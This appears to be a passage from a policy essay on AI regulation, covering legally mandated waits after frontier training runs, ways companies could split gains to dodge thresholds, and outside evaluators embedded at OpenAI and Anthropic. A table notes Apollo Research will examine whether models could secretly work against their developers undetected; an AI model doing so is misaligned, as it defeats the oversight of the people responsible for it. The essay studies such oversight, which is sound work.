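A waiting period removes the need to measure the pace of progress, but it still needs a test for which models it covers. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic's wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier", which could mean the company's own frontier or the whole industry's. Either way, the test can be hard to apply. Opus 5 was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, so the scores could not have shown whether Opus 5 advanced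 the frontier.

A company could also divide a large improvement into small ones. If the law covered any model that scored at least 3 points above the previous best, a company could train three models, each 2 points better than the last, and gain 6 points without waiting. Lawmakers could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed the wait. They could also apply the wait to every new model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, though this would delay some that weren't much better than their predecessors.

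The law would also have to define when training ends, since a company could otherwise use an unfinished version of the model for research, and which research must wait. Anthropic's rule covers research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. A new model that fixes the company's software or runs safety experiments might also speed up that research indirectly.

These questions are still easier to answer than whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, because testers can compare two models even if they don't know what would have happened without AI. Mistakes are also less serious, since including a model unnecessarily wastes a few weeks at most under Anthropic's version and up to three months under the proposed law.

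#### The cost to those who wait

Those weeks matter in a close race. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called Anthropic's separate six-week delay to its next training run "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waits voluntarily bears the whole burden while its competitors carry on, which is a reason to require the wait by law. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI cites the burden of its own September pause as a reason for common standards, though instead of a wait it proposes limits based partly on perplexity.

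The objection about cost partly conflicts with the objection that waiting achieves too little. A wait that barely slows a company's research should also cost it little. Even a longer wait would not satisfy some critics. Common Dreams reports that Representative Casar responded to the essay by again calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control".

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work within a company for weeks or months. They can examine unreleased models and internal records and follow up on anything that looks suspicious, so they don't depend on a test designed in advance. This access proved valuable when METR investigated Anthropic and revealed how close the company's private estimate had come to a doubling.

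Anthropic committed in September to giving evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Amodei says the work has begun. Altman pledged the same at OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase, which thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
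| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four evaluators will see "some of the same internal resources" that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code and training data. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot access Slack, where staff discuss their work, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

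Evaluators can therefore still depend on evidence that the company selects. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired say the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They may have a grievance, but Apollo's terms show how OpenAI could do so. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can disclose that the company refused to confirm something.

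None of this gives the evaluators power to stop a training run or a release. Under Amodei's proposals, that power would come from a separate requirement for independent testing, under which the government could block models it considers unsafe. Officials would then need their own standard for what counts as unsafe, and they would face the same problems as the companies in measuring automated research.
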